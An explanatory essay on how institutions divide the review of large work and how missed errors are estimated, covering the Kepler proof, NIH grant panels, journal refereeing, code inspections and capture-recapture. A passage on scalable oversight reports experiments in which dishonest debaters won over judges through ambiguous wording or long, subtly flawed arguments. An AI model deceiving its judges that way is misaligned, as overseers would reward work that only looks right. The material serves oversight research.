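# How institutions divide the review of work too complex for one reviewer

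## Four institutions and the ways they divide a review

Review is the examination of a piece of work by people other than its author, usually before anyone funds, publishes, ships or builds it. One competent reader may be enough for a short piece of work, but long proofs, research proposals, large programs and spacecraft designs are too much for one reader to check, so institutions divide the job among several reviewers. A reviewer here is any person or AI system asked to find what is wrong with a piece of work or to judge its merit. How institutions divide a review affects which errors the reviewers find. This now matters for AI too, because people increasingly have to judge AI output that they cannot check in full.

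The proof of the Kepler conjecture is a well-documented case of work too large for one reviewer. The conjecture, from a booklet Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611, holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees reviewed it for years before giving up, exhausted. The full proof came out in 2006, nearly eight years after it was submitted, without complete certification from the referees.

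The proof's length was the most obvious obstacle. It consists of a long mathematical text and a large body of computer calculation. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts well over 50,000 lines of programs for Hales's share of the calculations, in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages. Ferguson carried out many of the same calculations with a separate 137,000 lines of C. A computer proof of the four colour theorem, which also depends on checking many cases, took fewer than 3,000. A referee also needed expertise in solid geometry, graph theory, optimisation and numerical programming, which is an unusual range. The material was also hard to concentrate on. The journal editors wrote that the proof rested partly on a large number of inequalities "having little internal structure", so a reader had no pattern against which a wrong one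 would stand out.

The referees therefore checked only a sample of the proof. Most of the reviewing took place over three years in a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest, where they checked selected assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. According to *A Human Story of Curiosity and Relevance* (2026), the review took five years in all and left the jury "99% certain". Sampling gives good evidence about the typical step of a proof but much weaker evidence about the worst one. After publication, while writing out the proof more explicitly, Hales's team found that the original had not fully justified treating certain regions as simple polygons. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) calls this the most significant error that came to light. The team repaired it, along with hundreds of small errors, while producing a version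 in which a computer checked every logical step. That version, finished in 2014 after an estimated twenty work-years, confirmed the theorem. The number of small errors doesn't show how many the referees missed, because the team had by then rewritten much of the proof.

The classification of finite simple groups, an even larger proof, never had a single set of referees. It lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry and runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of it, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of its staff. Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also reports 34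 noteworthy deviations that the team had to resolve. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. A grant application contains no theorem to prove, and the safety of a bridge or a rocket depends on assumptions about materials, loads and operators that logic alone cannot settle, so institutions still rely on reviewers for such work.

### The four procedures

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sends each grant application to a panel of scientists. The panel has about twenty members, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived US government guide for applicants. At least three of them write critiques of the application and give it preliminary scores, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications. After the discussion,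 every member scores the application, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the results. Most of the final scores therefore come from people who had no duty to study the application closely. The number of applications has put pressure on these discussions. In September 2026, NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended a temporary rule under which most panels discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications.

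A scientific journal gives the central role to an editor, who reads each manuscript first and rejects it if its claims seem poorly supported. The remaining papers go to outside experts, typically two or three, with more for work that crosses disciplines. The publisher Springer Nature says in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* that its editors look for a range of reviewers who can assess different aspects of a paper, including all of its methods. The referees normally work separately, without meeting, and send written reports to the editor, who decides. The division of labour is loose. Each referee usually receives the whole paper and much the same request, so any difference in what they look for comes mainly from their training. The Kepler review, with its twelve referees and its seminar, was far outside this norm, and it led the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* to change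 their policy. They announced that referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, and would instead examine the authors' methods for preventing errors.

Software teams have the most explicit procedure. Michael Fagan introduced the formal inspection at IBM in the 1970s, and *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes its standard form. Usually four to six reviewers first read the code or document separately and note as many defects as they can. They then pool their findings, usually at a meeting, and the author fixes the defects. A typical release of one telephone-switching system at Lucent Technologies, with about half a million new or changed lines, could require roughly 1,500 inspections. Whether the meeting is worth the time is disputed. Many practitioners believed that most defects emerged from the group's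 discussion. Errors first found at the meeting, called the meeting gain, made up about 25 percent of the total in one measurement the paper cites and about 5 percent in another, from 50 industrial design inspections. In an experiment with graduate students, meeting losses (errors that an individual had found but the meeting failed to record) offset the gains.

Many teams have since given up the scheduled meeting and review each change as it comes. A programmer submits the change to a shared tool, which displays the old and new text side by side and runs automatic tests. One or two colleagues comment in writing, the programmer revises, and the change joins the main program once a reviewer approves it. The reviewer now reads the difference between two versions instead of a whole unit of code. This is quicker, but it can leave nobody responsible for reading the whole program.

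Engineering organisations review a design in stages because a wrong requirement costs far more to correct once the hardware has been built. NASA reviews a spacecraft's requirements first, then holds a preliminary design review once a design concept appears to meet them, and a critical design review before full manufacture begins. Further reviews precede testing and flight. At each stage the designers present their work to a board that includes engineers from outside the project. The project must resolve any issues the board raises or agree on a plan to do so. Specialists in structures, software or heat control often review their own subsystems beforehand, which leaves the board to judge whether the parts will work together.

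### The basic choices

Someone designing a review from scratch has six basic choices to make, and all four institutions use more than one of them.

- Repeat the whole review. In a replicated review, several reviewers each check the whole work with the same instructions. Software engineers have a version called N-fold inspection, in which N teams inspect the same document independently and a moderator removes the duplicate reports. The extra teams add something as long as they do not merely find what the first one found, but each of them costs as much as the first.
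- Divide the review by kind of error. One reviewer looks for faults in the hardware interfaces, say, while another looks for requirements that nobody could test. This is one form of divided review, meaning any review in which the reviewers get different assignments.
- Add a specialist. A medical journal may send a paper to two clinicians and also to a statistician, who can recognise mistakes that the clinicians would read straight past.
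- Cut the work into parts, so that each reviewer has less to read. This is the other form of divided review.
- Review in stages, with repairs in between. Later reviewers then read a cleaner version and spend less time rediscovering known faults. In exchange, the author has to wait for each stage to finish before the next can start.
- Combine the results. Every review with more than one reviewer needs a combination rule, which turns several sets of findings or scores into one decision. NIH takes an average. A journal editor weighs the reports by judgment, and an inspection team merges its lists of defects. A software team may let a single objection block a change.

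A characteristic risk of dividing work into parts is the interface fault, an error that becomes visible only when someone considers two or more parts together. A reviewer who sees only one part has little chance of finding it. The computer-checked Kepler proof gives a mild example. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh could work on it separately because the project had fixed the statement of each lemma in advance, so anyone's proof of a lemma moved the whole forward. Even so, Hales reports that the collaborators ended up with three subtly different libraries of basic facts about lists and had to reconcile them, though each library could be sound by itself.

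Reviewers also have limited time to divide between repeating each other's checks and making new ones. A second reviewer who checks the same thing may catch what the first overlooked, but many of their findings will be the same. Giving them different things to check covers more of the work but removes that second check. Porter and colleagues suggest that this is one reason software organisations rarely adopted methods that give each reviewer a narrow assignment. Many practitioners may have thought it too risky to take reviewers off general review to look for a few kinds of defect that might not be there.

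Earlier experiments were poorly suited to testing whether that caution was justified, because they mostly compared complete, named methods. N-fold inspection, for instance, repeats a general search with several teams. Phased inspection runs a series of small reviews in a fixed order, each usually devoted to one type of defect, and requires the author to repair all known defects before the next review begins. The two differ in the number of sessions, the instructions and the timing of repairs, so if one found more defects, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. Porter and colleagues argued for varying one feature at a time, which gives the most useful evidence to a designer who is free to choose each feature separately.

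### Finding errors and ranking merit

Institutions also use the word "review" to mean both finding errors and ranking merit. A reported error is either real or a false alarm regardless of what other work is under consideration, whereas ranking compares pieces of work that compete for money or space. A careful proposal on a minor question can reasonably rank below a flawed proposal on an important one, particularly if the flaw is easy to fix. Code inspection is almost entirely a search for errors. Journals do both, since referees look for mistakes and the editor also asks whether the paper is interesting enough to print. Engineering boards look for faults and then decide whether the project may proceed.

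Grant panels mainly rank applications. NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* describes the mission of peer review as identifying the strongest research with the highest impact, and the agency has moved checks of policy compliance from reviewers to its own staff. An application therefore need not be strong on every criterion to earn an outstanding score, and the written summary that applicants receive does not list every problem that reviewers noticed, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements* from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. In August 2026 NIH proposed withholding the final score and telling applicants and programme staff only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed".

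Research on panels shares this emphasis. Researchers tend to measure whether reviewers agree, rather than their detection rate, which is the share of a work's errors that a reviewer or team finds. Calculating a detection rate requires a list of the errors present, and researchers seldom have one for a grant application. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, set up four panels for research and had them score applications from a common set of 25. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between the panels was slightly below zero, so discussion had not brought the panels closer to a common verdict.

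Such low agreement is a serious problem for a funder who wants consistent rankings, but it doesn't show whether any of the panels noticed the real weaknesses in the applications. High agreement wouldn't have shown this either, because if every reviewer overlooks the same omission, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong.

The wider literature on grant review has the same limitation. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, examined reports of 50 changes to how funders choose projects. The benefits they list are mostly closer agreement between reviewers, less time spent writing and reviewing applications, cheaper panels, and more support for innovative or socially relevant research. They also report that training helped reviewers identify errors, but that result comes from a trial of journal reviewing, which they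 included as an exception to their rule against journal studies. Grant panels are therefore a reasonable source of evidence on how to merge scores, but they offer little on how reviewers catch mistakes. Studies of software inspection and journal refereeing offer better evidence on mistakes, especially experiments that planted errors in a work and counted how many the reviewers found.

People working on scalable oversight may need such evidence most. They look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that human supervisors cannot judge unaided. Developers train AI models partly on human judgments. People state which of a model's outputs (text, code or actions) they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the model knows more than its judges, they may reward work that only looks right. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute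 (AISI), proposes a general remedy, which is to reduce hard judgments to easier ones that people can make reliably. A judge might have help from an AI assistant, or listen to two strong models argue against each other. In factored evaluation, each judge sees one step of an argument without the rest. Several of the questions that AISI lists as open would be familiar to anyone who has run a review panel, such as whether to pool the answers of several judges, whether to give more weight to the confident ones, and whether to let them talk before they decide. Stating a preference is a form of ranking, but it helps here only if the judges notice the errors that should decide it. Results from human institutions may also be too optimistic for AI, because most people who write grant applications and programs are not trying to get a flaw past their reviewers. AISI cites earlier OpenAI experiments with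 human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous wording or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

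## How to tell how many errors a review missed

A review that reports eighteen errors may have caught nearly all of them or only a small fraction, and the reviewers can't tell which. To calculate a detection rate, researchers need an estimate of the total. They can get one by planting errors in the work beforehand, by comparing two reviewers' lists and inferring from the overlap how many errors both missed, or by waiting to see which errors turn up after the review.

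### Planting errors

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a planted-error test of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers started with three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. All three concerned medical records or communication, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could judge them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added nine major and five minor methodological errors to each paper.

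On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 percent. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so it would have been ordinary for a reviewer to find one error or four. The small rise from paper to paper probably doesn't mean that practice helped, because the later averages come from a somewhat better group. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first report of the trial, notes that reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who carried on.

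In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced who got which treatment. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training briefly helped reviewers find slightly more errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a home-study package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third, about six months later, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and the number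 of comparisons. The largest gain was about one error in nine, and even that is uncertain because many reviewers left the trial. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that the analysis included 418 of the 609 reviewers assigned to groups, and rates the risk of bias from these losses as high. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, found no other trial that measured error detection and calls the evidence low-certainty.

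The training had a clearer effect on the verdict. Of the reviewers who had studied at home, 92 percent recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. The papers were bad enough to reject, so most reviewers reached the right verdict even though they found only about a third of the major errors. One such review is enough for an editor who only needs to reject a bad paper, but an author who relied on it to fix the paper would leave most of the errors in place.

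Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, also found that reviewers who judged a manuscript more harshly had caught more of its errors. They invented a manuscript describing a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, of whom 203 replied. Those who recommended rejection had found an average of 39 percent of the major errors, compared with 30 percent for those who asked for revisions and 17 percent for the 15 who would have accepted the paper. About two thirds of all the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

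Counts like these can understate how many errors reviewers are able to find. In an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, according to HowStuffWorks, the 221 reviewers who replied found a median of two, and nobody found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who was apparently one of them, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. A reviewer who stops there scores three out of eight, whatever else they noticed. But this explanation works best for reviewers who reject a paper, and those reviewers found the most errors in both the later *BMJ* trial and Baxt's test. A reviewer who recommends acceptance has not stopped at a fatal flaw, so their low score is harder to excuse.

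The artificial setting can also distort the result. The *BMJ* reviewers knew the papers belonged to a study, and some traced the published originals. A few of these reviewers took publication as a sign of quality, while others guessed someone had tampered with the text and searched harder. Researchers can also plant only the errors they think of, and reviewers may catch those at a different rate from other errors. The same limits apply when researchers plant errors to test AI reviewers, as in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026).

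Planting mistakes that people really made partly helps. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe two software experiments by Briand and colleagues that used four requirements documents. The experimenters put back into each document the 15 to 29 defects that its writers had originally found or that had turned up later in development. These defects were at least natural, but they didn't include any that nobody had ever found.

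### Estimating from overlap

The second method needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who have checked the same work separately. Suppose the work contains N errors. The first reviewer finds a of them, the second finds b, and m errors appear on both lists. If the first reviewer catches any given error with probability p, and the second with probability q, then a is about pN and b is about qN. If the two also work independently, so that the second is no more likely to catch an error the first has caught than any other, then m is about pqN. Multiplying a by b and dividing by m makes the unknown probabilities cancel:

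N = (a × b) / m

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 errors. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different errors, which leaves about 12 that both missed. The second reviewer caught a third of the errors the first found (4 of 12). If the second reviewer also caught a third of all the errors in the work, the 10 they found imply a total of 30. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number both missed directly as (a − m)(b − m) / m, where a and b are the two reviewers' counts and m is the number in common. Here that is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

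The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. The mathematician George Pólya suggested it for proofreaders in 1976. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, readers soon pointed out that demographers had used the same estimate since the 1940s. Eick and colleagues brought it to software inspection in 1992.

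The estimate is very unstable when the lists are short. If the two reviewers above had shared three errors instead of four, the estimated total would have been 40, with 21 still hidden. If they had shared five, it would have been 24, with 7 hidden. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that the estimate becomes accurate, relative to the total, as the number of errors grows, provided that the reviewers work independently and each reviewer's chance of catching an error is the same for every error. The theorem guarantees nothing useful for a case as small as the one above, and its assumptions are a bigger problem.

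The estimate tends to be too low when some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose a work has 10 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10 percent chance of catching. Each reviewer will find about 11 errors, nine of them easy. About 8.3 will be on both lists, so the estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15. Together the reviewers will have found nearly 14 different errors, so they will conclude that about one remains, when about 16 do. Their lists overlap heavily because both found most of the easy errors, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger.

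Different specialities have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Suppose a paper has 15 statistical errors and 15 clinical ones. A statistician catches 80 percent of the statistical errors and 20 percent of the clinical ones, and a clinician does the reverse. Each finds about 15 errors, but they share only about 4.8, so the formula estimates a total of 47. Together they find about 25 of the 30 errors, leaving about 5, but the estimate implies that about 22 remain.

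Both distortions follow from one expression. Let P and Q be the two reviewers' average detection rates over all the errors, and let C be the covariance between their chances of catching each one. C is positive if the errors that are easy for one reviewer tend to be easy for the other, and negative if they tend to be hard for the other. The expected overlap is then N(PQ + C), so the estimate comes out near

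N × PQ / (PQ + C)

which is too low when C is positive and too high when C is negative. Two lists alone don't reveal C, since calculating it would require knowing which errors both reviewers missed. For two generalists with similar training, C is probably positive and the estimate is best read as a minimum. In a divided review, where the assignments keep the overlap small on purpose, it is of little use.

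Treating all errors as equally easy to find can make an estimate very inaccurate. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, studied a related problem, predicting how many misprints survive repeated readings. If readers catch 90 percent of misprints each time, and all misprints are equally easy to catch, only one in 10,000 should survive four readings. Tierney then let some misprints be harder than others while keeping the 90 percent average. In one plausible case, the expected number left was about twice the simple prediction after two readings, six times after three and 22 times after four, because the misprints left for later readings were mostly hard ones. Tierney suggests sorting errors into kinds of roughly equal difficulty and treating each kind separately. This would also correct the estimate for the statistician and the clinician, since the formula gives the correct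 15 for each kind of error. But sorting divides already short lists into shorter ones, which makes the estimates even less stable.

False alarms also push the estimate up. Two reviewers will seldom invent the same error, so a false alarm lengthens one list without adding to the overlap. If 3 of the first reviewer's 12 errors were false alarms, the formula should have used 9, and the estimate would have been about 22 instead of 30. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a simple text search with the proof's compiled files, which give an essentially complete record of which parts of the proof use which others. Only 82 percent of the search's matches were real, and the overlap estimate was 1.22 times too high, matching the expected 1 / 0.82. Anyone who uses the method on a review should therefore first check that the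 reported errors are real.

Porter and colleagues considered using capture-recapture in their experiment on code inspections at Lucent, but dropped it because inspectors often found completely different sets of defects. The formula divides by the number of defects found in common, so it gives no estimate when there are none. A lack of overlap could mean that many defects remain or that the inspectors had different strengths, or it could be chance. If two reviewers each find 3 of 15 defects, at random and independently, they will have none in common almost half the time.

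### Waiting for errors to surface

An organisation can also record the errors found after a review. Porter and colleagues judged this the most accurate of the methods they considered. They planned to follow the Lucent code through testing and into use, adding each new defect to the total. But the figures would arrive well after the project ended, and the researchers needed to know sooner because they were experimenting on a live product and had promised to stop any form of inspection that worked badly. In the meantime they compared the number of defects found per thousand lines of code, which meant assuming that all code starts out equally faulty. They acknowledged that this assumption was inaccurate.

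Late discoveries can also be hard to attribute. A defect found two years after an inspection may have been there all along, or a programmer may have introduced it later while adding a feature. The inspectors missed it only in the first case. Some defects never surface, so the final total is still a minimum.

The corrections that journals publish, known as errata, are a rough record of what their referees and editors missed. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* looked for corrections to 127 articles on clinical trials and found that 24 had at least one. The corrections covered 38 errors, six of them major, meaning they affected the main result and the study's conclusions. For instance, one article had wrongly reported that a drug dose had a significant effect.

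The number of corrections depends heavily on how hard people look for errors. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* describes a search of 100 published trial reports for contradictions, wrong arithmetic and similar faults. The search found 348 in 50 reports that journals had retracted and 131 in 50 that they had not. The median for the unretracted reports was zero, so the 131 were concentrated in a minority, but they had been in print for any reader to find. A work that many people use or build on will therefore tend to have more recorded errors than an equally faulty one that nobody reads. The gap in the Kepler proof came to light only because Hales's team went back to write the argument out in full.

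### Agreement and detection

All three methods are laborious. It is easier to measure how often reviewers agree, but reviewers who agree more often can find fewer errors. Suppose that ten of a document's 100 passages each contain one error. If two reviewers both flag the same two faulty passages and nothing else, they agree on all 100 passages but miss eight of the ten errors. If one reviewer instead flags five of the faulty passages and the other flags the remaining five, they find every error between them, even though they disagree on ten passages and agree slightly less often than chance would predict.

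Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, distinguishes errors peculiar to one reviewer from errors that come from something all the reviewers share, such as their instructions or the part of the text they were given. Comparing two answers cancels out both the truth and the shared error, leaving only the peculiar errors. Agreement therefore measures how much the reviewers differ from each other and can't reveal the errors they share.

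Gun tested this on four AI models that searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical debt covenants, which are limits that a lender sets on a borrower's finances. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules. Gun first changed one shared rule so that limits in attached loan contracts counted as well as those in the body of the report. The share of reports in which each model found a covenant rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so the change in results was barely visible in the agreement rate.

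Two other AI models then read in full 220 of the reports in which all four models had found nothing, and found a limit in 16 of them. In five of these, the relevant clause lay outside the passages that the four models had received. In eight, the instructions had not covered that kind of clause. In one, all four models had found the right figure, but an automatic check rejected their answers because the sentence ran across a page break. Gun estimates that the four models together missed one in eight of the reports that contained a limit. A standard statistical model that infers accuracy from the pattern of answers put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong at less than 1 in 10,000, while the full reading suggested about 1 in 20. Gun acknowledges that the second set of readers could also have shared errors, but they had to quote the clause they relied on and did not have to follow the rules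 that had misled the first four.

AI judges can also share errors that don't come from a faulty pipeline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that one grading model had confidently gotten wrong. The three models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation in the paper is that the written criteria pointed clearly to one answer, so every judge chose it even though the reference grade was different.

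Human experts can disagree because they notice different problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and scientists listed the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, and each model's list tended to combine points from several experts, so the models were not poor reviewers. The experts generally named different limitations that complemented each other. This largely explained their low agreement, and a score based on agreement would have counted it against them.

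## Having several reviewers check the whole work

The simplest way to use reviewers who notice different problems is to give each of them the whole work and merge their findings. Whether this replicated review is worth the extra effort depends on how many errors the later reviewers catch that the earlier ones missed.

Suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of catching any given error, and the reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − p, and k reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of errors that at least one of them catches is then

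1 − (1 − p)^k

The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30 percent of the major errors planted in the papers they reviewed, so p = 0.29 is realistic. At that rate, two reviewers together should catch 50 percent of the errors, three should catch 64 percent and ten should catch 97 percent.

Real errors differ in difficulty, so the formula overestimates how many errors several reviewers will find. Suppose half of a work's errors are easy, and each reviewer has a 55 percent chance of catching them, while the other half are hard, with a 3 percent chance. One reviewer still finds 29 percent of all errors on average. But three reviewers find 91 percent of the easy errors and only 9 percent of the hard ones. That is 50 percent overall, instead of the 64 percent the formula gives, and more than nine in ten of the errors they find are easy. Reaching 64 percent would take eleven reviewers.

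For two reviewers, the shortfall comes from the same covariance C that distorts the overlap estimate. If P and Q are their average detection rates, the share of errors that both miss is

(1 − P)(1 − Q) + C

In the example, C is about 0.07, so two reviewers miss 57 percent of the errors instead of 50 percent. When C is negative, the pair misses fewer errors than the formula predicts. A mediocre second reviewer with different weaknesses from the first can therefore add more than a good one with the same weaknesses.

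A manager can also use the formula to compare repeating a review with dividing the work into parts on the same budget. Suppose the budget covers three reviewers, who each catch 30 percent of the errors when they read the whole work. Together they catch 66 percent if their readings are independent. If each reviewer instead spends the same amount of time on a third of the work, they must catch 66 percent of the errors in that third to do as well, because nobody else checks it.

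Interface faults raise the detection rate that reviewers of separate parts need to match three full readings. If a fifth of the errors span two parts and go unseen, the reviewers must catch 82 percent of the rest, so tripling the time per page would have to nearly triple their detection rate. Uneven difficulty lowers the required rate because three full readings then catch fewer errors. In the example with easy and hard errors, the reviewers would need to catch only 50 percent, or 62 percent of the rest if a fifth went unseen.

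### N-fold inspection

In N-fold inspection, N teams check the same document separately. Experiments with this method show how much worse real teams perform than the formula predicts. Martin and Tsai (1990) tried it on software requirements in a pilot study, *N-Fold Inspection*, and judged it cost-effective.

In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin had nine independent teams read the requirements for a railway traffic-control system, which contained a known number of planted errors. Each team consisted of three final-year students and had six hours. One team found 35.1 percent of the planted errors on average, and all nine together found 77.8 percent. These rates appear in a later paper by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, which adds further experiments.

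*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) points out that nine independent teams with that average would have found 98 percent of the errors. The real teams missed 22 percent instead of 2 percent, and did about as well as three or four independent teams.

Kantorowitz and colleagues found the same pattern with two shorter documents: a two-page description of a costume shop's stock and order system, with 18 planted errors, and a three-page description of an automatic missile launcher, with 17. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the single-team rate.

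| Document | Students | Teams | One team | All teams pooled | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Final-year | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% |
| Costume shop | Final-year | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Missile launcher | Final-year | 8 | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97% |
| Costume shop | First-year | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% |
| Missile launcher | First-year | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% |

Repeating the review helped in every case, but it did not make up for inexperience. Eight teams of first-year students found fewer of the costume-shop errors than seven teams of final-year students.

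Different teams often missed the same errors. In one costume-shop experiment, seven teams reviewed a document with 18 planted errors. Six teams found the two easiest, but most of the others were found by fewer than half the teams, and three were found by none. If the paper numbers the errors the same way throughout, all three were omissions. The document didn't provide for online help, say what an invoice should contain, or distinguish seasonal stock from the rest. This could be chance, since 11 of the 18 errors were omissions. In another experiment, however, the instructor didn't explain that students should look for missing information and functions. The students found only a few errors of that kind, and the researchers discarded the results. Adding more teams with the same instructions would hardly have helped.

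Kantorowitz and colleagues describe these results with a simple model. A single team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest error. The chance falls in a straight line as the errors get harder until it reaches zero, and no team finds the errors beyond that point. For final-year students, the line reaches zero about four fifths of the way through the errors. The model then predicts that one team finds 36 percent of the errors and nine teams find 71 percent, much closer to the observed 78 percent than the basic formula's 98 percent. In this model, the second team adds 14 percentage points, the third adds 7 and the ninth adds only 1.

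The model's ceiling on the share of errors that reviewers can find is less certain than its prediction of diminishing returns. The researchers set the ceiling by counting the errors that no team in an experiment had found, but one more team might have found some of them. They were guessing when they suggested that professionals could eventually find 90 percent.

Extra time helped much less than extra teams. Teams had 20 minutes in one costume-shop experiment and 40 minutes in another, and the detection rates were roughly the same. This counts against dividing a document that short, because reviewers would gain little from having more time for each page. It doesn't settle whether to divide a work that takes weeks to read, because someone reviewing the whole work may have no attention left for the later parts.

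The 2025 paper attributes the missing 20 percentage points to the students' nearly identical training and their use of the same inspection method. Uneven difficulty could produce the same shortfall, and the pooled rates can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper also reports an experiment that partly tests them. Twenty-three engineering students at Ohio State University inspected software requirements by two methods. One was to work through a checklist, and the other was to build a model of the requirements in a software tool, run it through a set of scenarios, and look for faults in the recorded results. The researchers then formed hypothetical teams by combining the students' separate lists of faults.

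Mixing computer science students with electrical engineers made no detectable difference, but mixing the methods helped. On the medium-sized documents, teams of four checklist readers missed an estimated 32 percent of the defects, teams of four tool users missed 15 percent, and teams with two of each missed 4 percent. The tool was better at revealing missing and superfluous requirements, while the checklist was better at revealing incorrect ones, so each method covered some of the other's weaknesses.

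The exact percentages are uncertain because the documents contained natural defects, whose number the researchers estimated by capture-recapture. They also put the same 23 students in many overlapping teams, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they are. The students had all attended the same training sessions, so the finding that mixed backgrounds didn't help may not apply to professionals who have spent years in different fields. Still, the teams that mixed methods did better on documents of every size, which is some evidence that sharing a method causes reviewers to miss the same defects.

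### The Lucent experiment

Porter and colleagues tested repeated review on a live project at Lucent, where developers were writing a compiler of more than 55,000 new lines. They studied 88 inspections from June 1994 to December 1995. As each unit of code (usually about 300 lines) became ready, they randomly chose how it would be inspected. One or two teams inspected each unit, and a team had one, two or four reviewers besides the author. When there were two teams, the author sometimes had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began. The researchers ruled out two teams of four as too expensive.

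The reviewers were drawn at random, mostly from a pool of 11 developers with at least five years at the company. They had no checklists or special roles, so everyone had the same general task.

The paper's abstract reports that none of these choices significantly affected detection. Teams of four took more labour than teams of two but found no more defects per thousand lines. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four, or even one team of two. Repairing the code between sessions brought no clear improvement, and with teams of two it raised the median wait before the meeting from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers stopped using that arrangement after four inspections.

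In the detailed results, however, a lone reviewer found fewer defects than a team of two or four. The researchers stopped single-person, single-session inspections after seven because they were ineffective, but the early stop probably doesn't explain the lower count. Lone reviewers worked mainly early in the project, when inspections in general were finding more defects, and they still found the fewest. Two reviewers working separately did as well as a team of two.

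The lack of any gain beyond two reviewers is harder to explain. When reading alone, members of four-person teams found as many defects per line as members of two-person teams, so they weren't leaving the work to their colleagues. They weren't repeating each other's work either, since in the typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list. Teams of four should therefore have found nearly twice as many defects as teams of two.

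Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost some of this gain at their meetings, where they rejected more of the individual findings, possibly including real defects. The experiment may also have been unable to detect the gain. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, which is three or four in a 300-line unit. With numbers that small, one unusually faulty unit can affect the results more than an extra reviewer does.

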